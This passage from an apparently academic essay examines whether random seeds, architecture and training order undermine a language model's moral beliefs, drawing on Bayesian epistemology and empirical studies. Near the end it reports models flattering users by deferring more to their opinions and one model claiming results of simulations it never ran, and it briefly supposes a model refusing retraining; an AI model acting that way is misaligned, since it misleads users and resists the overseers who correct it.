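Vavova doesn't calculate how far the woman's confidence should fall, though she notes that a 70 per cent chance of priming should worry her more than a 30 per cent chance. We can get a figure from Yeo's formula. Suppose an unprimed reader has a 0.9 probability of being convinced if the therapy works and 0.1 if it doesn't, while a primed reader is always convinced. With a 50 per cent chance of priming, the probability of being convinced is 0.95 if the therapy works (T) and 0.55 if it doesn't (F), so a reader who started at 0.5 should end at 0.63. She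 should end at 0.72 if the chance of priming is 30 per cent, and at 0.57 if it is 70 per cent.

Unlike priming, a seed doesn't favour one conclusion. Suppose half the runs respond to the data as well as an unprimed reader does, and in the other half the seed picks a verdict at random. T is then 0.7 and F is 0.3, and a model that concludes white lies are wrong should have a credence of 0.70 in that conclusion. Priming, with the same chance of distortion, left the reader at 0.63, because a primed reader is certain to accept the conclusion even if it is false, while a seed would produce the false verdict only half the time. If we use 0.8 and 0.2 for the undistorted runs instead of 0.9 and 0.1, A's credence falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

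Engineers could estimate how often the seed determines a run's verdict by checking how often pairs of runs agree. If it does so in half the runs, and the other runs all give the same verdict on a yes-or-no question, two runs chosen at random will agree 62.5 per cent of the time. The questions would have to be about as hard as the one about white lies, because runs that agree about torture may still disagree about tact.

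### What engineers selected for

Evolution selects for survival and reproduction rather than truth, yet it has made animals fairly reliable about cliffs and tigers, because false beliefs about such things are dangerous. Vavova uses this example in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* to show that a process can select for something other than truth and still lead to true beliefs. To show that such a process is a bad influence on our moral beliefs, a debunker must also show that the beliefs it favours differ from the true ones. We can ask whether this is so for each part of a set-up.

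| Choice | What engineers selected it for | Could this track moral truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed drawn at random | Nothing | No, though it doesn't favour error either |
| Learning rate tuned for lower error | Predicting text | Indirectly, if what people write about morality is a guide to what is right |
| Architecture chosen for performance and cost | Predicting text, speed and price | Performance might, in the same indirect way, but cost would not |
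| Training order chosen with moral aims | Verdicts the engineers approve of | As far as the engineers' own moral views do |

Even if human writing is a guide to what is right, tuning the learning rate may have lowered prediction error mainly on nonmoral text, such as football scores or computer code. To find out whether the tuning improved the model's moral beliefs, engineers could start by measuring the error on moral passages separately.

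Cost has even less to do with morality. If engineers remove layers to save electricity, the saving gives us no reason to expect the smaller network to judge white lies better, though it doesn't show that the network judges them worse. T and F depend on how removing the layers changes the network's verdicts, and nobody seems to have measured this for moral questions.

Choosing the training order with a moral aim can make a model's verdict worse evidence than choosing it with no moral aim. Suppose the engineers think white lies are wrong and keep changing the order until the model agrees. They would have got this verdict whether or not it was true, so T and F are both close to 1 and the verdict adds nothing to the engineers' own opinion. They could instead choose the order by testing models on other moral questions whose answers they are confident they know, without looking at white lies, much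 as doctors try out a medical test on patients whose condition they already know. The model's verdict on white lies could then be evidence, provided that skill at the test questions carries over to this one.

We need to consider the engineers' motives only because we know so little about how a model reaches its verdicts. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill argues, in work that Yeo endorses, that if the immediate causes of a moral belief already show whether it is reliable, its more distant causes add no further evidence. If researchers found that A condemns white lies whenever a question is worded like a sermon, we could lower our confidence without asking why the engineers chose A's architecture. Lowering it again because they chose the architecture to save money would count the same defect twice.

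### Can A set aside all its moral beliefs?

We can't decide whether good prediction tracks moral truth without knowing something about what is right and wrong. Vavova uses this to pose a dilemma for debunkers. If we may rely on some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and survival is good, we can see that evolution has led us to some true moral beliefs, and we can use these to correct the others. If we may not rely on any, we can't tell whether the beliefs that evolution favours are true, so we have no evidence that we are mistaken. She compares the second case to being asked whether two sealed boxes hold the same kind of thing when you don't know what is in either.

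A debunker will object that relying on moral beliefs begs the question. If an optometrist says you may be colour-blind, you can't reassure yourself by pointing at a chair that looks blue and insisting it is blue. Vavova doesn't decide whether the objection succeeds, because her dilemma is meant to work either way. She concludes that the debunker has given us no good reason to think our moral beliefs are hopelessly mistaken, but she doesn't claim to have shown that they are true.

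The dilemma doesn't seem to protect A much from doubts about its seed. These doubts concern only white lies and perhaps some similar questions, so A can keep its other moral beliefs while it examines the doubts. But its conviction that torture for fun is wrong won't help it correct its view of white lies.

Vavova considers a case similar to a random seed, in which someone who knows nothing about American politics draws a name from a hat to find out who the nineteenth president was. With 45 names in the hat, the chance of drawing the right one is about 2 per cent. Vavova argues that this evidence of error, which seems to require no knowledge of the subject, relies on our knowing that nothing connects who was president with which piece of paper is drawn. A has to assume something similar about morality and random number generators, but the assumption is modest, and A can make it without deciding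 which acts are wrong.

The dilemma has more force when doubts about the architecture extend to all of A's moral beliefs. Suppose a debunker argues that A's architecture makes it favour sweeping rules. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the true moral rules are sweeping, and A can't answer that after setting aside every moral belief it has. It would then have no basis for estimating T or F. Not knowing T and F is different from knowing that they are equal, so A would have no argument for returning to its prior.

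### Defeat without an estimate of reliability

Korman and Locke argue in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* that debunkers don't need to estimate reliability. On their view, accepting that your moral beliefs have no explanatory connection with the moral facts is enough to defeat those beliefs.

Korman and Locke illustrate the view with Lois, who has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true. (The conjecture, which is unproved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.) She then sees a video of a hypnotist tossing a coin to decide whether to give her an intuition for or against the conjecture. Lois could reply that if the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so there is no possible situation in which she believes it and it is false. They think she should still suspend judgment, because her belief has nothing to do with the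 mathematical facts. If we replace the coin with a seed, Lois is in much the same position as A.

Lois could easily have been wrong, since the coin might have landed the other way. Korman and Locke's other example is Neora, who believes in an all-powerful deity and then learns that she lives in a computer simulation. Its designers found that they could produce conscious inhabitants only by giving them a strong disposition to believe in such a deity. If Neora relies on her belief, she can argue that the deity could not easily have failed to exist and that she could not easily have believed otherwise. By this reasoning she could not easily have been wrong, yet she still ought to give up the belief. A would be like Neora if its architecture made it strict about white lies and engineers had kept that architecture because no other would train successfully.

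This verdict conflicts with a principle that Clarke-Doane and Baras examine in *Modal Security*. According to the principle, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong, and sensitive if she would not have held it had it been false. On this principle, A's seed can undermine its belief, because the generator could easily have chosen seed 41. The architecture might not undermine it, if the engineers would have chosen the same architecture in any similar situation and the truth about white lies could not have been different. The principle has critics besides Korman and Locke. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) argues that the principle is false if knowledge is an achievement that depends on the knower's abilities.

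Yeo's formula leads to the same conclusions that Korman and Locke reach about Lois and Neora. The hypnotist was equally likely to give Lois her intuition whether or not the conjecture is true, and the designers would have given Neora hers whether or not there is a deity. In both cases T equals F, so each woman should return to her prior. As with pre-rationality, the formula works for necessary truths if we read the likelihoods as statements about evidence. We can therefore agree with Korman and Locke about these cases without accepting that a lack of explanation directly defeats a belief.

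Their principle is also harder to apply to A and B than to Lois. In its original form, it requires a person to give up a belief if she thinks no facts in the relevant domain explain the belief or are explained by it. Whether it requires a model to give up its moral beliefs doesn't depend on the model's seed. If moral facts help explain what people write about morality, they help explain what both models learned from that writing, so the principle gives neither model a reason for doubt. If moral facts don't help explain that writing, both models should give up their moral beliefs, and perhaps the people who wrote the text should too.

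Korman and Locke later replaced this version in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (2021), pointing out that a fact belongs to many domains. The belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is about sunrises, and past sunrises help explain it. But the belief is also about tomorrow, and nothing about tomorrow explains what anyone believes today. Their new principle concerns the facts that explain a person's belief and that she treats as reasons for it. Her belief is defeated if she isn't entitled to think that these facts support it, given everything else she ought to accept.

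The difference matters in their example of Jack, who learns that a proton has passed through a cloud chamber and automatically concludes that there is a streak in it. He then discovers that a neuroscientist who knew no physics gave him this habit because the neuroscientist liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". Jack's reason is a fact, but it supports his conclusion only if protons leave streaks, and he has no good grounds for believing that they do. A may be in a similar position. It treats what people have written as a reason to think white lies are wrong, but B reached the opposite conclusion from the same text because its seed was 41 rather than 42. A can keep its belief if the text supports it without further assumptions, but the belief is defeated if that support depends on an assumption that came from the seed.

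This version requires facts about what evidence supports that don't depend on anyone's prior. Korman and Locke acknowledge that subjective Bayesians would disagree, because they accept only deductive support of this kind. An objective Bayesian could accept the principle more easily, but would have to show that the text supports one view of white lies over the other. The principle concerns whether to keep a belief, not how strongly to hold it. If the seed determines the verdict in only some runs, A would still need estimates like Yeo's to choose among 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50.

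## Where does the comparison with priors fail, and whom does the failure help?

Some parts of a set-up don't behave like a prior, although permissivists and believers in uniqueness have both so far treated A's set-up as if it gave A a prior. Training order is the clearest example. Suppose that A and B have the same architecture, hyperparameters and initial parameters, and train on the same fables and court judgments, but A gets the fables first and B gets the court judgments first.

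### The same evidence in two orders

A Bayesian would reach the same credence whichever texts it read first. Suppose the fables are three times as likely if white lies are wrong as if they are not, and the court judgments are half as likely. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian who reads the fables first moves to 3 to 1 and then to 3 to 2, while one who reads the court judgments first moves to 1 to 2 and then to 3 to 2. Both end with a credence of 0.6 that white lies are wrong. This example treats the two kinds of text as independent, but the result doesn't require that. Conditionalizing on the fables (F) and the court judgments (C) gives P(wrong | F and C) in either order, because "F and C" is the same evidence as "C and F".

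Gradient descent is different because the effect of each step depends on where the previous step left the parameters. Let g_F and g_C be the gradients of the two losses at the starting point, which measure how steeply each loss rises as the parameters change. Let H_F and H_C be the curvatures, which measure how quickly those gradients change. With a learning rate of η, a step on the fables subtracts ηg_F from the parameters w. The gradient on the court judgments is then about g_C − ηH_C g_F, and the second step subtracts η times that amount. After both steps the parameters are

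w − ηg_F − ηg_C + η²H_C g_F.

In the reverse order, the last term is η²H_F g_C. The two results therefore differ by

η²(H_C g_F − H_F g_C).

For example, let w be a number that measures how strictly a model judges white lies, and let it start at 0. The loss is ½(w − 1)² on the fables, which pull w towards 1, and ½(w + 1)² on the court judgments, which pull it towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the fables takes w to 0.5. The gradient on the court judgments is now 1.5, so the next step subtracts 0.75 and w ends at −0.25. In the reverse order, w goes to −0.5 and ends at +0.25. The first result minus the second is −0.5, which matches the formula's 0.25 × (−1 − 1).

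The table compares these steps with a Bayesian whose prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and whose likelihood is e^(−loss).

| Learner | First text | w after the first text | w after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Fables | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Gradient descent | Court judgments | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Bayesian | Fables | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bayesian | Court judgments | −0.5 | 0 |

The Bayesian agrees with gradient descent after the first text but moves less in response to the second. From 0.5 it covers only a third of the distance to −1, because it is now more certain about w. Gradient descent covers half the distance each time, so the later text counts for more than the earlier one. An engineer could imitate the Bayesian by lowering the learning rate from 1/2 to 1/3 after the first step. In a large network no single learning rate would work, because the data determine some combinations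 of parameters much sooner than others.

Smaller steps reduce the effect. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two orders end only 0.0002 apart. Order then matters little if engineers shuffle the texts, but it can still matter a lot if each kind of text comes in one long block. At a learning rate of 0.05, a hundred steps on the fables followed by a hundred on the court judgments leave w at about −0.99, while the reverse order leaves it at about +0.99. Engineers usually shuffle the text for pretraining but carry out later training in stages, as in the experiment that swapped DPO and GRPO, so order probably matters most in those later stages.

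In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) measured the difference in four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Sweeney took pairs of sources, such as computer code and news, and trained each model for one step on each source, in both orders. Sweeney then used the formula to identify which of the two resulting models had followed which order. It was right in 66 of 72 cases, where guessing would average 36. The formula generally needed both models. Given only one, it was right 78 per cent of the time for one of the four language models and did no better than chance for the rest.

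The order affected some tokens (words or pieces of words) far more than others. For code and legal documents, nine of the twenty most affected tokens were digits. When Sweeney trained one model with less weight on the ten tokens that contributed most to the gap in loss between the two orders, the gap fell by a median of 32 per cent. Doing the same to other, equally common tokens had almost no effect. Two models with nearly the same overall scores might therefore differ noticeably on a narrow topic, though none of these tests involved moral questions.

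The trace also faded with more training. In the runs that initially showed it, a median of 7 per cent remained after sixteen further steps on a third source. All these results come from a few steps of plain SGD, and the formula is a poor guide to AdamW, an optimizer many language-model developers use instead. Order may well matter more with AdamW, because AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients. Sweeney reports that such averages make the effect of reordering proportional to η rather than η², which is larger when η is small.

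### Can a Bayesian account for order?

A defender of the comparison could reply that earlier training supplies the prior for later training. Bayesians use each posterior as the prior for the next piece of evidence, so the fables might form A's prior for the court judgments. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, similarly propose training a model on simple definitions of honesty first, then historical examples of corruption, and finally complex ethical dilemmas. They expect values learned early to be harder to remove than values added after pretraining, but they have not tested this.

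The reply explains why A and B respond differently to the court judgments, but not why they still differ after training on everything. A Bayesian's prior for the second text contains everything it learned from the first, so the order makes no difference in the end. In the one-parameter example, the later text also has the greater influence, which is the opposite of what Aydin and colleagues expect. They may still be right about large networks, where early training might determine which of many solutions a model ends up near. Even if they are, conditionalization from a shared prior could not have produced both A and B.

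Another reply appeals to uncertain evidence. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She changes her credences that it is green, blue or violet, but the glance need not make her certain of anything, so she may have no proposition to conditionalize on. Under Jeffrey conditionalization, the experience gives her new credences in the colours, and she keeps her credences conditional on each colour. Her new credence that the cloth is wool is then the sum, over the three colours, of

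P_old(wool | colour) × P_new(colour).

Under this rule, the order of the evidence can affect the result. If one glance sets her credence in green to 0.8 and another sets it to 0.4, she ends with whichever figure came last. Order-dependence alone therefore doesn't prove that a reasoner is irrational.

However, whether order matters here depends on how we describe the glances. Suppose she starts with even odds. We can say that the first glance multiplies her odds on green by 4, which raises her credence to 0.8, and that the second divides those odds by 6, which lowers it to 0.4. If we reverse the glances and keep these factors, her credence falls to 0.14 and then rises to 0.4, the same final value. Order matters only if each glance sets her credence to a fixed value, whatever it was before.

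Jeffrey's rule is also a poor description of a gradient step. The rule changes the credences in a few alternatives and holds everything conditional on them fixed. A gradient step can change all the parameters at once, and it need not hold any set of conditional probabilities fixed. Training also gives the model the exact words of a text, so the text is not uncertain in the way the colour of the cloth is, although the model may have reason to doubt what a fable teaches.

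Training order therefore helps the debunker, even if many priors are rational. If A and B started with the same prior and learned the same things, at least one of them failed to conditionalize. Schoenfield's broader notion of epistemic standards doesn't remove the problem. She treats standards as a function from bodies of evidence to states of belief, so the same standards applied to the same evidence give the same beliefs, and the fables and court judgments are the same evidence in either order. A then has a reason for doubt like that of the student in DRUG, who may have reasoned badly.

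A could escape only if the order of the texts was itself evidence, as the order of letters between two friends might show which friend lied first. A random shuffle contains no such information.

### A preference that varies with the data

A related problem arose in the early-stopping example, where the prior that matched gradient descent became weaker as the data grew. In *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) considered cases where many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. They asked, more generally, whether there is a fixed score, chosen without looking at the data, such that training always ends at whichever of these settings has the lowest score. A prior would provide such a score, since a Bayesian ranks settings that fit equally well by their prior probabilities.

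In linear models, training ends at the setting that fits the data and has the lowest score, where the score is the distance from the starting point. When two parameters had to add up to 1, training from (0, 0) ended at (0.5, 0.5), the nearest setting that fits. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for some networks with a single hidden neuron, no fixed score predicts where training ends. This could happen if settings P and Q both fit each of two datasets perfectly, but training from the same starting point led to P on one dataset and to Q on the other. A fixed score would then have to be lower for P than for Q and also lower for Q than for P. Zhang and colleagues believe this dependence on data is common in neural networks, though their proofs cover only small ones.

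If A's set-up works like this, no single prior explains what it would have concluded from every possible corpus. We can still find a prior that fits the one corpus A had, as we did with 0.5. But this is a weak defence, because we could do the same for any credence short of certainty, just as a person who chose her prior after seeing the evidence could justify almost any conclusion.

How suspicious this is depends on what the preference varies with. In the early-stopping example, it varied only with the inputs, so the learner could not have adjusted its prior to suit a conclusion. We cannot rule out such an adjustment in the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, because there the preference can also depend on the outputs in the data.

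A permissivist has an answer here that she lacked for training order. Schoenfield's standards don't have to come from a prior. Once engineers fix the seed and the order, a set-up maps each dataset to one trained model. A permissivist who isn't a strict Bayesian could therefore still count the set-up as a way of going from evidence to belief.

The objective Bayesian can criticise someone who expects emeralds to be grue for starting with a bad prior, but she can't make that criticism of A if A's set-up doesn't correspond to a prior. She could object instead that A's credence doesn't fit the evidence, but that requires her to know what the evidence supports. She could also object that A's set-up would violate conditionalization on other data, but this would apply to B as well, so it gives no reason to prefer B's answer.

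### Predicting text and judging lies

Even a perfect match with a prior would involve the wrong kind of prior, because P(f) is the probability of a function from text to predictions about text, and "white lies are wrong" is not such a function. We could ask how likely a network of A's kind is to answer "wrong" to a certain question once it fits the training data, but that would be the probability of an answer, which might change with the style of the question. We gave A and B priors of 0.5 and 0.06 as starting points that would explain their credences, and nobody could have found those numbers by examining an untrained network.

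Wu makes a similar distinction between learning about events and learning about reports of events. A model that learns only from text gets reports, and people don't report things in proportion to how often they happen. Wu cites a study by Paik and colleagues in which text-only models' answers about the colours of objects followed how often writers mention each colour more closely than they followed human judgments. A model could correct for this with information about how people decide what to write about, but Bayes's theorem doesn't supply that information.

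White lies are an especially hard case. Nobody complains about a white lie that is never discovered, so people probably write more about the ones that went wrong than about the ones that worked. A model could predict this writing very accurately and still overestimate how much harm white lies do.

This gap weakens the permissivist's defence of A, because a starting point for predicting text may imply nothing about what anyone should initially think about lying.

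It also removes the target of some debunking arguments. Suppose A's 0.8 is only a forecast that four out of five writers would condemn the lie, which we can check by counting writers. If a random seed made the forecast inaccurate, A is mistaken about what writers would say, but the debunker has not undermined a moral belief. To find one, the debunker must look for the point at which A stops forecasting and starts giving its own opinion. For most chatbots this probably happens in fine-tuning, when engineers train the model to answer as a single speaker. A seed or training order that matters only at that stage may therefore deserve more attention than the architecture.

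### A cause of standards

Another reason a set-up is not a standard is that a reasoner must trust her standards, in Schoenfield's sense, to make her confident of truths and doubtful of falsehoods. Sally the atheist can trust her way of weighing arguments about God to do this, but nobody trusts a learning rate of 0.0003 to do it. The engineers expected it to reduce prediction error, and A may not even know what it was.

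Schoenfield's reply to White's belief pill relies on this attitude, because the permissivist she describes judges the pill by the standards she already holds. An untrained network has no standards, so it has no basis for preferring seed 42 to seed 41. Once trained, it could refuse to be retrained from another seed, but it had no way to refuse the first.

The case of the woman from a religious community suggests that the set-up should be treated as a cause of A's standards rather than as one of them. Her community gave her the standards she now uses and trusts to judge arguments. Similarly, A's set-up and training data may have caused A to weigh honesty against kindness in a certain way, and the permissivist should call that way of weighing rational. If A has no such way of weighing, and the set-up simply determined its answer, then A is closer to the woman in ZAPPER, whose belief was determined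 by a scientist's coin, and the permissivist defence would not cover A.

A debunker loses much less if the set-up is only a cause, because neither Vavova's definition of an irrelevant influence nor Yeo's formula requires the set-up to be a prior. The debunker has to give up only the shorter argument from "the engineers gave A a bad prior" to "A's belief is irrational".

### The training process and the trained model

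If the relevant standards are the ones that training produced, we have to decide which reasoner we are judging, the training process or the trained model. Both take in text and produce something we could call a conclusion.

| | Training process | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A distribution over functions | Its trained parameters |
| Takes in | The training data | A prompt |
| Produces | The trained parameters | An answer |

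A's credence of 0.8 is part of the result in the column for the training process, but it is a prior in the column for the trained model, because A holds it in any conversation about white lies before the user offers evidence.

From the second point of view, A and B are like two people who have forgotten most of what they read but kept the opinions it gave them. A can often produce arguments that it met in training, but it no longer has the corpus and can't weigh it again. This makes the charge of having the wrong prior harder to state, because we can no longer ask only whether A responded correctly to the corpus. We can also ask whether 0.8 fits the arguments that A can still produce, and whether A responds sensibly to new ones.

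The training process and the trained model can also differ in how well they reason. Wu points out that a model may update as a Bayesian would within a prompt even if its training was not conditionalization over its parameters. Conversely, if a corpus contained mostly bad arguments, a perfectly Bayesian training process might produce a model that argued badly, since bad arguments would be the best prediction of what comes next.

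This separation helps A against the objective Bayesian, because a defect in how training began need not be a defect in how A reasons now. It also means that A cannot defend its reasoning merely by showing that its training process was sound. Whether A's standards are sound is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested several models for the kind of consistency that Bayesians require.

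### Do trained models reason like Bayesians?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. They used a requirement called the martingale property. Suppose a model is given a series of coin tosses and assigns heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. It can also predict the toss after that, first assuming the next toss lands heads and then assuming it lands tails. If the model is Bayesian and treats the order of the tosses as uninformative, the average of its two probabilities for heads, weighted by the probability it gives each assumption, must also be 0.6. Falck and colleagues found violations of this requirement. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. They concluded that this kind of learning is not Bayesian.

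Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, but measure how much less accurate this makes their predictions. They gave two Qwen models 256 examples of a yes-or-no outcome and compared the models' predictions with the correct Bayesian ones. After a small adjustment that ruled out zero probabilities, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. For comparison, the loss from predicting a fair coin flip is one bit. The models' predictions were also closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a learner that counts frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

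Reordering the examples still changed the predictions. Chlon and colleagues traced this to the positional encoding, the part of the architecture that represents where each word comes in the text. An architecture can therefore give a trained model a habit that conflicts with Bayesian standards, even if it affects training much as a legitimate prior would. Chlon and colleagues also proved that averaging a model's predictions over the possible orders can't increase its expected loss. If the order of the arguments about white lies has no significance, a user could present them to A in several orders and average the answers.

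The effect of order may be larger in tasks that resemble ordinary judgment. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes simulated trials in which large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, but the probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong early evidence. Instructing the models to use Bayesian updating did not remove such deviations. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, so results from older models may understate how well current ones update.

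The most favourable evidence comes from models that can reason at length before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. They told each model the prior probabilities and how likely each protein was to produce each experimental result, then asked it to identify a hidden protein. Without extended reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein averaged more than 30 percentage points below a Bayesian's. With it, newer models came close to the exact Bayesian answer. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. When allowed to write and run code, it matched the Bayesian.

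These models were given a prior and likelihoods, which nobody can give A for white lies. Success at the protein task shows that a model can calculate from the numbers it is given, but not that its own numbers are reasonable. Filbry and colleagues came closer to A's situation by using Twenty Questions to compare each model's beliefs about a hidden animal with what its own likelihoods implied. Reasoning helped here as well, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A permissivist would welcome this result because she asks only that A follow its own standards, but an objective Bayesian would also want to know whether those standards are right.

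### Consistency on moral questions

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, applied the same idea to moral judgments. They asked models for the probability that an action was moral, the probability of a further piece of evidence if the action was moral and if it was not, and the probability that the action was moral given that evidence. They could then compare the last answer with the value Bayes's theorem gives from the others, without deciding which moral view was correct.

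For example, suppose A has a credence of 0.8 that a certain white lie is wrong. It puts the chance that the listener had asked for an honest opinion at 0.6 if the lie is wrong and 0.3 if it is not. On learning that she had asked, A should move to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.06), or about 0.89. If it moves to 0.97, it has overreacted by its own standards. Changing A's prior to B's would not excuse the mistake.

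Atwell and colleagues also tested whether models agreed too readily with users. They compared how far a model moved towards an opinion when the user held it and when an unnamed third party did. An opinion that counts as evidence should have some effect in both cases, so the comparison helps to separate flattery from reasonable deference. On morality and two other subjects, models moved further for users. This usually made models that already overreacted to evidence less consistent, though it sometimes accidentally helped models that had reacted too little. Further training that rewarded Bayesian answers reduced both problems, so developers can improve a model's standards of consistency without changing its original training set-up.

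Deference may also depend on how far apart the opinions are. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models moved towards an opposing moral view when it was fairly close to their own, but much less once the distance passed a threshold that varied by model. In a check outside morality, it found no significant effect of distance for three of the four models. A permissivist might approve of the moral pattern, because someone whose view is very different from A's may weigh the evidence differently, and Schoenfield's atheist has no reason to defer to a priest who does that. But the same pattern could come from a habit of compromising on small differences, which would not require A to have any view about whose standards are better.

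We also need to know whether A's answer expresses a belief. Wu describes the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that someone believes a claim only if her credence in it stays above a threshold of at least one half whenever she supposes something compatible with her other beliefs. Suppose A's credence that a white lie is wrong would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if A supposed that the friend's novel was already in print. If A's other beliefs allow for that possibility, then on Leitgeb's view A has a high credence in the claim but doesn't believe it. Wu also cites studies in which chatbots dropped correct answers after a user merely challenged them. These results suggest that a first answer is not enough to identify a belief, though they don't prove that models lack beliefs.

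A model may not even have a single set of credences. Filbry and colleagues checked whether models gave probabilities that would let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. For instance, someone who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every test found such inconsistencies in more than half the scenarios. Asking the questions in one conversation reduced the rate to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4.

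Filbry and colleagues suggest that no common representation keeps answers consistent across separate conversations. If so, we may need to examine the standards of A in a single conversation rather than those of A as a whole. We supposed that A's credence averaged 0.8 over hundreds of wordings, but it might be 0.95 in one conversation and 0.6 in the next. The average would then describe A's output but not a credence that A holds in any conversation, and we would have to ask separately for each conversation whether it is rational to keep the belief.
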